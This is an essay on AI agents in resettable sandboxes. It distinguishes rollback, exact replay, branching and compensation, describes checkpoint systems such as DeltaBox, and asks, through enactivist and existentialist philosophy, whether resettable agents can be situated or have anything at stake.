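# Resettable sandboxes, exact replay and irreversibility in the environments of software agents

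## What it means to reset, replay and undo

A software agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment based on what it observes. Most current agents are language models that use tools to run shell commands, edit files, query databases and fill in web forms. Developers usually train and test them in a sandbox, a software environment that is isolated from outside systems and that its operator can discard or restore to an earlier state. Some philosophers, mainly enactivists and existential phenomenologists, link being in a situation to having a life that can end, a history that runs only once and choices that nobody can take back. A resettable sandbox seems unlikely to provide any of these. How unlikely depends a good deal on what "resettable" means, and people use the related words "reversible", "replayable" and "undoable" loosely.

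Suppose a coding agent is asked to free disk space in a repository. It runs a shell command that deletes a directory it mistakes for old build output. The directory held the only test data in the sandbox, and the tests now fail. The operator has a checkpoint, a stored copy of the sandbox's state from a minute earlier, and performs a rollback, which restores that state and undoes every change made in the sandbox since then. The agent runs again and this time leaves the directory alone.

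### Five senses of "reversible"

The agent could not have undone the deletion on its own. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a company preprint that grades agents' tool calls by how far one can recover from them, sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the acting party must already be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In the example, the checkpoint is a full record, but only the operator can use it. Had the agent first committed the directory to Git, the version-control program, it could have restored everything itself. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the command, what else is in place, and who is trying to recover. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) likewise lists creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but deleting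 unique data without a backup as irreversible.

The deletion could still be reset from outside, whether or not the agent knew of the checkpoint. An agent on a laptop with Git and no snapshots can undo its edits, but no operator can reset the machine. Undoing reverses one act, while a rollback discards everything since the checkpoint, including good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a whole-file snapshot brought back the starting text and erased what another writer had added since.

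The second run went differently from the first although the sandbox started in the same state. Rollback therefore does not guarantee exact replay, which means running again from an identical state with identical inputs and getting the identical course of events. Runs can differ because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, the time has changed, and a website that the agent consults may have changed too. How far an operator can suppress these differences is a complicated technical question. Exact replay can also be possible where rollback is not. A deterministic program does the same thing on a second machine as it did on the first, but the files it deleted on the first stay deleted unless someone kept a copy. Recorded replay is a weaker form of replay that feeds the logged outputs of a run back in instead of computing them again. It lets the operator watch the deletion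 happen a second time, but the model makes no choices during the replay.

The operator can also start several continuations from one checkpoint, such as one in which the agent deletes the directory and another in which it asks first. This is called branching. Search procedures use it to let an agent try out alternative next steps and return to the most promising. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding successful attempts, uses it to start many rollouts (complete attempts at a task) from the same state. Branching is the hardest of the five senses to distinguish from resetting, since anyone who can restore a checkpoint once can usually restore it twice. But a system can support one without the other. An operating system can split a running program into two copies that both continue, but returning to the moment of the split requires a frozen third copy. An outside service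 might reset a test account every night but never allow two versions of it to exist at once.

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened. Our agent might generate fresh test data, and the tests would pass, but on different files. The idea comes from database research. *POLAR* (2026), a system for blocking risky tool calls, traces it to the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, which splits a long job into steps and gives each a compensating step to run if a later one fails. Zhai and colleagues mention sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the similar example of sending a cancellation message after an erroneous notification. Nobody can roll back, replay or branch the person who read the first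 message, so compensation is the only option. A reset can also work where compensation can't, as when nobody can regenerate lost data but a checkpoint restores it in full.

Compensating for an action can be almost the same as undoing it. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then dropped the table. An empty internal table that SQLite had created to keep count of row numbers stayed behind. For most users the change is effectively undone, but the database isn't exactly restored. *POLAR* points out that reinforcement-learning research has for some years treated reversibility as a matter of degree, for instance as a learned estimate of how well an agent can get back to where it started.

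People disagree about particular cases even when they apply a written definition. Sufi rated a sample of tools from the pair's own catalogue, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were closer to irreversible. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and is also a coauthor, the ratings can't settle which labels were right. The mismatches came partly from different assumptions about who can perform the recovery and whether an outsider has been watching, and the senses above differ on these same points.

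### How a checkpoint works

Some of a sandbox's state is on disk, such as source files, installed packages and caches. The rest is in memory, in running programs with their variables and open files. Tools that restore only the disk leave running programs with state that may no longer match the files. Suppose the coding agent uses a Python session that stays open between actions, and the session listed the repository's contents just after the deletion. If the operator then restores the directory, the session's list will still omit it, and so will any later step that relies on the list. A mismatch can also occur when a program is restored to an earlier moment but the files it depends on still contain later edits.

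In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sandbox that captures files and memory together. It uses copy-on-write for files. At a checkpoint, the system freezes the current layer of files and adds an empty writable layer on top. When the agent next changes a file, the system copies the affected blocks into the top layer and changes the copy, leaving the frozen version intact. It also records deletions only in the top layer. To roll back, the system switches to the earlier stack of layers and adds a new one on top. The switch takes the same time however old the checkpoint is.

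The system saves memory by a different method, splitting the agent's process in two once it has finished an action and is waiting for the language model's next reply. One copy carries on and the other stays frozen as a template. The two share memory until one writes to it, so the split takes little time or extra memory. CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving running programs, also writes an image to disk in the background in case the system later has to drop the template. To restore, the system kills the current process, switches the file layers and splits a new process off from the template. It sends the new process no commands until both the files and the memory are in place.

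The restored worker process in the sandbox resumes at the instruction right after the checkpoint, "entirely unaware of the rollback", as Dong and colleagues put it. The language model runs elsewhere and receives text, so whether its replies could reflect the rollback depends on what text the restored process sends.

Dong and colleagues timed all this on searches through coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. The searches averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores each. For comparison, they also ran E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandbox systems that save whole virtual machines, and a baseline that copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats every earlier action.

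| System | Mean checkpoint time | Mean restore time |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| Copy files and repeat all actions | no memory checkpoint | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox does its checkpoint work while the agent waits for the model, so the agent loses no time. If the template is gone, a restore from the image on disk takes 9.29 ms. The developers took these measurements themselves, after installing the rival systems on their own hardware, and the gap might be narrower on another workload. It is still wide enough to show that rollback need not be kept for emergencies, since at two milliseconds each, a search can roll back after nearly every action. The same mechanism also supports branching, and it started up to 64 copies from one template in between 0.55 and 5.1 ms each.

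Every checkpoint also leaves some state out. DeltaBox doesn't save the operating-system kernel inside its virtual machine or files outside the repository it manages, and it doesn't undo changes on remote machines. If the agent had written to somebody else's database during the minute that was rolled back, the entry would still be there.

### Resetting the environment, the agent or both

In DeltaBox, the process that runs the agent sits inside the sandbox, so a rollback restores both the agent and its surroundings to an earlier state. Other designs separate the two. In *TenonAgent* (2026), a controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation history and the model's context, which is the text the model reads to produce its next reply. Each action runs as a fresh process, and anything that must last goes into designated directories. The controller can therefore tear down and rebuild the sandbox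 between actions without losing the agent's memory.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a rewind menu from which the user can restore the code and keep the conversation, restore the conversation and keep the current code, or restore both. Even if each option worked perfectly on the deleted directory, the three would leave the agent in very different positions.

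If only the environment is rolled back, the directory is there again, but the agent's context still contains the deletion and the failing tests, so the agent can take the mistake into account. If only the memory is rolled back, the agent finds failing tests in the repository, has no record of having caused them, and may well look for a bug that somebody else introduced. If both are rolled back, the first run survives only in places that the agent cannot see, such as the operator's logs and the bill for computing time. Zhai and colleagues count the time and the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as sunk costs that no rollback recovers.

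A user can try to do one of these and end up doing another. Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes made with its file-editing tools, but generally not those made by shell commands. Our agent used a shell command, so if it had edited nothing else since the checkpoint, the menu would not offer to restore code. A user who rewound the conversation would reset the agent's memory, but the directory would still be missing.

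Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, and its effects on the world, which are only partly recoverable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates rollback of internal records, of half-finished workflows and of outside effects such as payments, and finds that rollback of outside effects is the rarest in existing systems. For people the difficulty is almost reversed, since they can often put a thing back where it was but can't return their own memory to an earlier point.

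Rolling back the environment or the context does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, however, training uses the scores of finished rollouts to change those weights after the sandboxes are gone. A run can therefore affect the model's later behavior even after both the environment and the context have been reset.

### Situatedness and the question it raises

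Enactivism holds that a mind is the activity of a self-maintaining being to which its surroundings matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* dates the view's first statement to *The Embodied Mind* (Varela, Thompson and Rosch, 1991). Enactivism belongs to a wider family of views sometimes called situated cognition, and being situated can require little or a lot. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, call a cognitive phenomenon embedded if it depends causally on things in the environment. A coding agent whose next command depends on the last one's output would seem to meet that condition, if it has cognition at all, and resetting the sandbox doesn't change that. Being situated in the fuller sense means being in particular circumstances that shape what one does and in which something is at stake.

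Enactivists hold that a system has something at stake because it is precarious, meaning that it would break down if it stopped maintaining itself. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, use the example of a living cell. Its membrane keeps in the reactions that produce the parts that repair the membrane, and each of these processes would run down without the others. The paper calls a system cognitive when the norm of its own continued existence and flourishing governs its behaviour. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into three kinds of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic) and illustrate them with a glider, a travelling pattern in the Game of Life. The glider is a curious example for this report because the Game of Life is a deterministic computer world that anyone can restart and replay exactly.

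Besides precariousness, there is historicity, which means that what a being is and can do depends on the particular path it has taken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a core commitment of enactivism, which holds that a creature's past interactions with its environments shape how it carries out any given cognitive activity.

An environment that someone can save, roll back and run again may lack something that situatedness in the fuller sense requires, and the different senses of "reversible" matter here for different reasons. If the operator can restore a checkpoint, it is doubtful whether the agent has anything to lose. Exact replay and memory resets also make it doubtful whether the agent has a history. Whether a choice closes off other choices depends first on what the agent itself can undo, and the agent that deleted the test data could not get it back.

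## The enactivist case that situated beings have a life to lose and a history

The idea that things matter to a being because it can die predates enactivism. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Martin Heidegger, based it on metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). The matter in an organism's body keeps breaking down and leaving, so the organism, unlike a stone, can keep its form only by taking in new matter and turning it into more of itself. It therefore depends on its surroundings, and it dies if this process stops. Jonas held that this constant possibility of death gives an organism a concern with its own existence. Heidegger had written about death as something a person faces in deciding how to live, and Jonas extended the idea to everything with a metabolism, down to the simplest cell.

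### Why self-production is not enough

Enactivists describe organisms using the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, which they took from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used it to describe how living things are organized. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) restates the definition as two requirements. The processes that make up a system must keep regenerating the network of processes that produces them, and they must mark the system off as a unit from its surroundings. A living cell meets both requirements. A crystal growing in a supersaturated solution organizes itself and may last a very long time, but it forms only once, and nothing in it rebuilds the processes that made it.

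Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis, or self-production, has no degrees. A cell with a slowly failing membrane is as autopoietic as a healthy one until it falls apart. The definition separates the living from the dead, but it doesn't make one survivable condition better for the cell than another. It therefore can't explain why the failing membrane would matter to the cell while the cell is still alive.

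Di Paolo's answer was adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment so that it avoids paths that lead to its breakdown. Suppose a bacterium drifts into water that is getting too salty. It is still alive, but it will die if nothing changes. If it swims away or adjusts its chemistry in time, it has responded to where things were heading. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for this way of dealing with one's surroundings as good or bad for oneself. As Di Paolo and colleagues stress, an adaptive act takes time, has a deadline, and leaves things different from how they were.

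Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, uses this reasoning against computationalism, the view that computation can explain life and mind. He argues that computationalism cannot explain meaning, because only an individual that can die has a perspective from which things have meaning. Such an individual must constantly create the conditions of its own existence, "which is unique and irreplaceable". When it adapts instead of disintegrating, it expresses a value that belongs to its way of life, and more refined norms come from this. Froese expects this to disappoint anyone who wants a functionalist solution, one that depends only on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of.

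Being "unique and irreplaceable" is a further condition beyond precariousness, which concerns how a system's parts depend on each other and leaves open whether an outsider could rebuild the whole. If a laboratory could record a bacterium down to the last molecule and rebuild it after its death, the bacterium would still have to repair its membrane and get away from salt while it lived. It would be as precarious and adaptive as any other bacterium, but its existence would not obviously be irreplaceable.

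One could answer that the rebuilt bacterium is a new individual, so the first one did die. But then a stored copy doesn't prevent death, and a software agent restored from a checkpoint would seem to be a new individual too.

### History as a change in what is possible

Di Paolo and two colleagues set out their view of historicity in a dispute over the free energy principle, a mathematical framework from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The framework treats an organism as a system that settles into a steady state, in which its variables keep changing but the probability of finding it in any particular condition stays the same. Di Paolo and his colleagues object that living things don't have a fixed range of possibilities to settle into.

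Their definition uses the language of dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. One equation, with fixed parameters for string length and gravity, describes how that state changes, today or next year. In a historical process, the parameters themselves change, new variables appear and old ones drop out, and the laws that lead from one state to the next may also change.

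One of the paper's examples is an infant who moves from crawling to walking. A model that tracks the order in which muscles fire during crawling doesn't by itself generate the order for walking. At most, it can reconstruct the new order once the infant is walking steadily. This is because walking changes what matters to the infant, who no longer needs to manage how much weight rests on each hand but now has to balance over two feet, and can carry things or hold on to the edge of a table. The paper also cites metamorphosis in insects, where the body changes far more drastically, and habits, which it treats as impossible without a history.

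Restoring the current values of a few variables does not take a living being back to an earlier point in its life. If somebody put a walking toddler on hands and knees, the toddler would be in a crawling posture but would get up again. Returning the toddler to the crawling stage would also mean reversing changes in bone, muscle and nerve, and perhaps in the house, where the parents have by now moved everything breakable to a higher shelf. Enactivists hold that organisms and environments shape each other, and Di Paolo and colleagues quote Evan Thompson's description of the lived body as "thick with its own history", with habits that extend into its surroundings.

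A software checkpoint can store much more of what a restoration would have to bring back. If an agent in DeltaBox changed what it could do by installing a new tool or rewriting one of its own scripts, a rollback would reverse that change too. Historicity determines how much a restoration has to cover, but it doesn't follow that restoration is impossible.

A process whose outcome depends on its history can also be repeated exactly. In one example, an urn starts with a red ball and a white ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color. The first few draws strongly affect the final mix. A computer that simulates the urn from a fixed random seed (the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices) will repeat the same draws and produce the same final mix every time.

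An enactivist can fairly reply that the urn isn't historical in the required sense, because its rule never changes. But whether a system's rules change depends on the level of description. A processor's instructions stay the same while an agent rewrites its scripts, and presumably the laws of physics stay the same while an infant learns to walk. If fixed rules at a lower level keep the agent from being historical, it is hard to see why they wouldn't do the same for the infant.

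Di Paolo and colleagues reject an attempt to explain away historical change as switching between existing regimes within a single lifelong steady state. They say this view would make all our activities statistically routine and couldn't account for learning to drive. They also follow the theorists Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil in holding that organisms undergo historical changes continually and at every scale. A coding agent seems to change much less. Its context and files change during an episode, but its weights normally don't. This difference is real, but it concerns how much history the agent has and would remain even if nobody ever took a checkpoint.

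### The argument against resettable environments

Froese and Di Paolo et al. were criticizing computationalism and the free energy principle, not sandboxes. The following argument is therefore a reconstruction from enactivist claims, and none of these authors should be held to it in this form.

1. A being is situated in the fuller sense only if something is at stake for it.
2. Something is at stake for a being only if it has to maintain, by its own activity, an existence that would otherwise end.
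3. If somebody can restore that existence after it ends, the being does not stand to lose it.
4. A situated being also has a history that changes what it is and what it can do.
5. If somebody can return the being to an earlier state with no trace of what happened since, it does not have such a history.
6. The operator of a fully resettable environment can do both of these things to the agent inside it.
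7. Therefore an agent in a fully resettable environment is not situated in the fuller sense.

The argument has little force if the operator resets only the environment. If an experimenter resets a maze before every trial, the mouse still gets older, hungrier and better at the maze. It can die, and its history includes runs whose traces have been erased from the maze. A coding agent that keeps its conversation after a deleted directory is restored has a memory of what happened, as the mouse does, but not a life to lose. Enactivists would add that skills and habits belong partly to the surroundings. If a potter's workshop went back to its state of ten years ago, the potter would still have lived those years but would lose some of what they had made possible.

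If the operator resets only the agent, the premises about restoring an existence and erasing a history are both relevant, but the second doesn't quite fit because traces of the history remain outside the agent. The agent with a rewound memory finds test failures that it caused, much as a person with amnesia might come home to letters in their own handwriting. Anyone who thinks that an agent and its environment have a joint history should hesitate to call this one erased. The history disappears from everything the agent can reach only when the operator resets both the agent and the environment.

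The requirement that a being maintain its own existence does not rule out any kind of reset. A coding agent on a laptop without checkpoints fails it just as badly as one in DeltaBox, because the operating system and the electricity supply keep the process going and the agent does not work to keep itself from falling apart. If enactivists are right about this requirement, present agents have nothing at stake whether or not anyone can reset them, so deleting all the checkpoints would not give them a stake.

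The argument depends mostly on the claim that a being cannot lose what somebody else can restore, which seems too strong. A climber with a rescue helicopter on call still has a good reason not to fall, since the helicopter may not come. Likewise, an operator who can restore an agent may decide not to. The claim is more plausible if restoration is certain, complete and free, but then it applies to far fewer cases than the phrase "resettable environment" suggests.

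Enactivists have another reason to distrust outside control. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) contrasts autonomous systems, which govern themselves, with a bank machine that people control from outside. An operator who decides which of an agent's actions will stand has a great deal of outside control. But power over a being does not by itself determine how the being works. A hen's metabolism is still self-maintaining even though a farmer decides whether the hen lives.

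### The glider

The glider, which Beer and Di Paolo use as a toy model, can be used to test whether exact replay excludes precariousness. It is a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A glider has five live cells and returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

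*Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Randall Beer's finding that gliders satisfy both of Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. The live cells keep producing the configuration that produces them, and a border of dead cells separates it from the rest of the grid. Beer found the same of blinkers, which alternate between two positions, and of blocks, which are squares of four live cells that never change. The paper extends the result to all stable, oscillating and travelling patterns as a working hypothesis, without a formal proof.

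A glider is easy to destroy. There are about 16.8 million ways to fill the 24 cells around a glider and its border, and more than 99% of them destroy it at the next step. Nobody can recover it by running the rule backwards, because many grids lead to the same successor. For example, a single live cell on an otherwise dead grid dies at once, and so do two live cells side by side. Both leave an empty grid, so nobody can tell from the empty grid which came before it.

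Yet anyone who saved the grid beforehand can reload it and watch the same events again, cell for cell. So someone outside the world can replay a destruction exactly, even if nothing inside the world can undo it. If the glider ran into another pattern twenty steps after the save, it will run into that pattern twenty steps after every reload, unless someone changes the grid. The coding agent's second run turned out better because it was not an exact replay.

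Beer and Di Paolo argue that systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility each depend on which aspects of a system are hardwired by its definition and which emerge. The emergent aspects are vulnerable because they disintegrate without ongoing maintenance. In the ordinary Game of Life, the grid and the update rule are hardwired and never wear out, but the glider is emergent and can fall apart. The more of a system that has to emerge, the more of it can fail. A living cell, for instance, has to maintain even the chemical components that take part in its reactions. Keeping a saved copy of a system does not change which of its aspects are vulnerable.

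The same distinction can apply to a sandbox. The agent is given its processor and model weights and has no part in maintaining them. Its process and files can be destroyed, but they mostly persist until something interferes with them, so they are fragile in roughly the way a vase is. On this account, software agents fall short of cells because so much is provided ready-made, and a sandbox without rollback would hardly change that.

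The glider doesn't show that a being with something at stake could be replayed exactly. Few people would say that anything matters to a glider, let alone a block, and enactivists needn't say so, because Di Paolo requires adaptivity and a glider does nothing to avoid a pattern in its path. But people have built working computers inside the Game of Life, and the rule doesn't obviously exclude a pattern that detects damage and repairs itself in time. Such a pattern would replay as exactly as the glider does. An enactivist who denied that anything mattered to it would need a reason other than a lack of precariousness or adaptivity. Froese's demand for a unique and irreplaceable existence might be one. Another might be that a simulated metabolism is not a metabolism, but that would be an objection to simulation, not to resetting.

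### Enactivist verdicts on language models

Enactivists have reached firm conclusions about language models without relying on the issue of resetting. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that human language has three characteristics that these models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness. On their account, tensions drive everything an agent does, and relieving one tension creates another. A hungry animal that goes looking for food spends energy and gets hungrier. Similarly, a remark may settle one awkwardness between two people and create a new one, which keeps the conversation going. A language model continues a sequence of text, and nothing in its own existence depends on how the conversation turns out.

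Birhane and McGann distinguish precariousness from precarity, a person's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury through taking part in social life. They illustrate what is at stake for human speakers with "algospeak", the coded language that people use on heavily controlled online platforms. They conclude that language models in their present form cannot be linguistic agents in the way humans are, and that the missing features are probably incompatible in principle with current architectures. Their case concerns language, so it applies less directly to an agent that mainly runs shell commands.

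Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, come closer to such agents because they also examine the extensions that let a model use tools and act. The revised version, published in a journal in 2025, mentions OpenAI's newly launched ChatGPT Agent. The paper tests language models against three conditions for autonomous agency. The models fail the individuality condition because they are not the product of their own activity and are not directly affected by it. They fail the normativity condition because they don't generate their own goals. They partly fail the interactional asymmetry condition, which requires an agent to be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest calling the models "interlocutor automata" rather than autonomous agents.

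The claim that a model's activity doesn't affect it directly fits a chatbot better than it fits a coding agent. A chatbot's weights stay the same whatever it writes, but a coding agent can fill up its own disk, break the tools it relies on or kill the process it runs in. Being able to damage itself doesn't mean that it produces itself, though, and the task of freeing disk space still came from the user. The verdict on the first two conditions therefore also holds for coding agents. The third is more debatable, because a coding agent does choose what to inspect and when to act.

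A language model that existed in only one copy would fail the same conditions. A robot that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts would come closer to meeting them, even if its engineers kept a complete copy of it.

### Does anything follow from having to keep going?

Some critics doubt the first step, from self-maintenance to mattering. Villalobos and Ward (2014), in *Living Systems*, point out that nobody thinks a candle flame consumes wax because it wants to go on existing, or that it values oxygen. They ask why living things should be different. In Maturana's original theory, as they present it, organisms are natural systems like any others, and their processes have no goals and are subject to no standard of good or bad. The enactivists kept this theory's description of how organisms work and added what Villalobos and Ward call an existentialist attitude, which they trace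 to Jonas and through him to Heidegger.

The enactivists' main example is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. What it senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. Thompson infers that sugar has significance for the bacterium as food, because being food is a relation between the sugar and this particular metabolism. Villalobos and Ward accept this description of the loop but deny that purpose or value follows from it. They allow that enactivists might justify their attitude in some other way.

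An enactivist can reply by appealing to adaptivity. A flame keeps itself going while the wax lasts, but it doesn't regulate itself in response to signs of danger, as the bacterium in salty water does. This separates bacteria from flames, but I doubt it meets the objection, because we can also describe this regulation without mentioning purposes. A receptor changes shape, a molecule binds to the motor, and the bacterium turns. Villalobos and Ward regard adaptivity and sense-making as further developments of the same commitment and don't examine them separately.

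The other reply, from Jonas, is that we are living beings who know from our own case that things matter to us, and it would be odd to ignore this when we study life. This starting point is reasonable and doesn't depend on deriving value from a loop. But it is a single case in which mortality, metabolism, a nervous system and experience all occur together, so we can't tell from it which of them makes things matter. The argument against resettable environments works only if mortality is necessary. If experience were enough, the decisive question would be whether a software agent has any, and the existence of a checkpoint on the operator's disk would not settle that.

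## The existentialist case from finitude, risk and commitment

A separate argument against resettable environments concerns choice rather than metabolism or self-maintenance. Turning down a job in one city to take a job in another is a serious decision partly because the person can't go back and make it again. If an act commits an agent only when it permanently closes off other possibilities, then an agent whose operator can restore the moment before any choice would never commit itself to anything. Existentialist philosophers have long linked commitment to irreversibility, but they disagree about where the irreversibility comes from.

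### Heidegger on death and Sartre on the immortal

Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) traces commitment to death, and Bowring's *Death and the Form of Life* (2022) sets out the reasoning. People are always unfinished, because they live toward things they have not yet done or become. These things already belong to them, as an outstanding debt belongs to an account. Death is the last of them, so it belongs to a person from the start rather than arriving from outside. Nobody else can undergo it for them, and no later possibility can replace it. Heidegger calls it the "possibility of the impossibility of existence". A person who faces death stops drifting among whatever options turn up, understands that their possibilities are limited, and takes responsibility for choosing among them now.

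An agent with a backup seems to lack this kind of finitude, since another run can always follow the last one. Removing the backup wouldn't supply it, because Heidegger is describing how a being understands its existence in the light of its end, and not just the fact that it stops, as every computer process does. If an operator deletes a coding agent for good after one task, the agent is no closer to having that understanding.

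In *L'être et le néant* (*Being and Nothingness*), Jean-Paul Sartre (1943) agrees that human beings are finite but denies that death makes them so. He criticizes Heidegger and the novelist André Malraux for assuming that death is why we can't take back what we do. His phrase for taking back an act, *reprendre mon coup*, suggests a player taking back a move in a game.

Sartre imagines an immortal who gives up possibility B to realize possibility A. With endless time, the chance to do B may well return, but only after the immortal has already refused it, so it will be a different chance and the first will be gone forever. An immortal who leaves home and moves back a century later comes back as someone who once left. For Sartre, being finite means choosing one possibility to the exclusion of others, which an immortal must also do.

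Bowring doubts that choice would still matter to an immortal. With unlimited time, an immortal could overcome every obstacle and try every way of living, so no single choice would be urgent or defining. In a Borges story that the article cites, the immortals are listless, and each is bound to compose the *Odyssey* at least once. Bowring also argues that only a mortal can attribute significance to its own past, and mentions Simone de Beauvoir, who hurried to see her dying mother. But the mother's death set the deadline in this example, so an immortal daughter who stayed away would also have lost the chance permanently. A change in the surroundings can close off a possibility even for someone who lives forever.

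### Why Sartre's version matters more for resets

For Heidegger, the main issue would be whether the agent has a final end that it can face. For Sartre, it would be whether a second chance comes after the first, which depends on what the operator restores.

A stored copy makes an agent at most something like an immortal, and Sartre held that even an immortal is finite, because time is irreversible and it cannot take back a choice. If the operator restores a deleted directory but leaves the agent's memory alone, the agent faces the same choice again, having already got it wrong once. It is like Sartre's immortal, who may get another chance at an option it passed over but cannot undo having passed it over. If the operator restores both the directory and the memory, nothing in the agent or the repository marks the second occasion as later. This comes close to taking back the choice inside the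 sandbox, although time outside has gone on as usual. Sartre's argument, like the enactivist one about history, therefore counts against resettable agents only when the reset is full.

Sartre's theory also requires conscious beings that choose their own ends, and he defines a situation in terms of those ends. In his example, a thirsty traveler is climbing a dusty road, and people refuse the traveler a drink because he has no money or comes from another country. These facts make up a situation only in light of the goal that the traveler may now be too tired to reach. Our coding agent got its goal from a user. If it has no ends of its own, it isn't in a situation in Sartre's sense, with or without checkpoints.

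### Arendt on deeds and forgiveness

In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958) argues that irreversibility arises between people. She separates making things from acting, which for her means doing and saying things among others. An action starts a process whose results the person can neither foresee nor undo. Her remedy is forgiveness, which releases people from the consequences of what they did. Without it, she writes, we would remain the victims of a single deed forever, like the sorcerer's apprentice who doesn't know the words that break the spell.

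Arendt holds that people cannot forgive themselves and depend on others, who forgive what was done for the sake of the person who did it. She contrasts forgiveness with revenge, which follows automatically, and so predictably, from the first wrong. She also contrasts it with the way a maker undoes an unsuccessful object, as when a carpenter breaks up a table and starts again. She thinks it dangerous to treat human affairs this way, because people who do so give up the remedies that belong to action and are left with violence.

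A rollback is more like breaking up the table, whereas forgiveness leaves the deed in the past, where everyone can remember it. An operator who knows that the agent deleted the data and still gives it the next task with the same permissions is doing something closer to forgiving, if a program can be forgiven. Compensation also leaves the deed in the past, but a refund can make up for a loss without involving any attitude toward whoever caused it.

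On Arendt's view, whether an agent acts among other people matters more than whether anyone can restore its environment from a checkpoint. Deleting a file in a sandbox that nobody else uses is closer to making than to acting, even if no other copy of the file exists.

Arendt pairs forgiveness with promising, which lets people commit themselves despite an uncertain future. A promise binds because others can confirm that the one who made it is the one who must keep it. Suppose a coding agent promises a user that it will make a backup before every deletion, and the user then rewinds the conversation to before that message. The user remembers the promise, but the agent has no record of it. This differs from a person forgetting a promise because the user who received the promise removed it from the agent's memory.

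### Dreyfus on commitments that people can withdraw

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied similar ideas to computers, drawing on the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. In *Kierkegaard on the Internet*, Dreyfus (1996) starts from Kierkegaard's complaint that the press promoted risk-free anonymity and idle curiosity, letting readers hold opinions about everything without having to act on any of them. A version of the essay became the last chapter of *On the Internet* (2001), which holds that meaning requires commitment and that real commitment requires real risks.

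Kierkegaard described three spheres of existence. In the aesthetic sphere, people look for interesting experiences. In the ethical sphere, they choose commitments and take responsibility for them, and in the religious sphere, one unconditional commitment determines who they are. Dreyfus (2002), in *Anonymity versus Commitment*, suggests that information technology can support the first two but tends to undermine the third. It offers plenty of interesting experiences in simulated worlds without risk. It also makes commitments easy to take on but equally easy to drop, and a commitment that people can revoke whenever they like does little to bind them. Someone who commits unconditionally, perhaps to a vocation or another person, risks losing something they could not simply replace by choosing again.

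Dreyfus's argument doesn't fit most sandboxes well because it assumes that the person who commits is also the one who can withdraw. His internet user joins a group knowing that leaving will take one click. In DeltaBox, the operator or a search procedure performs the rollback, and the restored process can't tell that it happened. If revocable commitments are weak because people count on having a way out, a checkpoint that the agent doesn't know about can't weaken its commitments in that way. An agent that took more risks because it had its own rollback command would be much more like Dreyfus's user.

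Critics have also questioned whether serious commitments have to be unconditional. Petrik, Kilybayev and Shormanbayeva, in *The internet, identity and intellectual capital*, argue that Dreyfus conflates practically ultimate and epistemically ultimate commitments. For example, a doctor might put medicine before everything else in her life and still be willing to change her mind about what good medicine is. *A critique of Dreyfus's Kierkegaardian analysis of the internet* (2018) argues that online relationships can be authentic without ultimate commitments. Either criticism would make it harder to infer that a commitment is empty just because someone can withdraw from it.

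### Aaronson and the refresh button

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024) argues that AI, at least as people use it now, is "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible", and so in some sense "it never really 'commits' to anything". In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave while working on AI safety at OpenAI, he says that he has never wanted to frame an AI's poem or picture, however good, because he always knew that refreshing the browser would give him a thousand more that were equally good on average. If a person picks one of the thousand poems, Aaronson suggests, that person has made the real decision.

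Aaronson then admits to being "completely unfair to AIs". He grants that an AI genius could change the world's taste just as human geniuses have, if everyone agreed not to look at the 10,000 other things it could have produced. But he thinks people's intuitions may develop this way even if it is unfair. He was blunter in an earlier poem, *We Are the God of the Gaps*, in which the limits that "we'll strategically redefine as our last strengths" include the fact that nobody can copy, back up or reset us.

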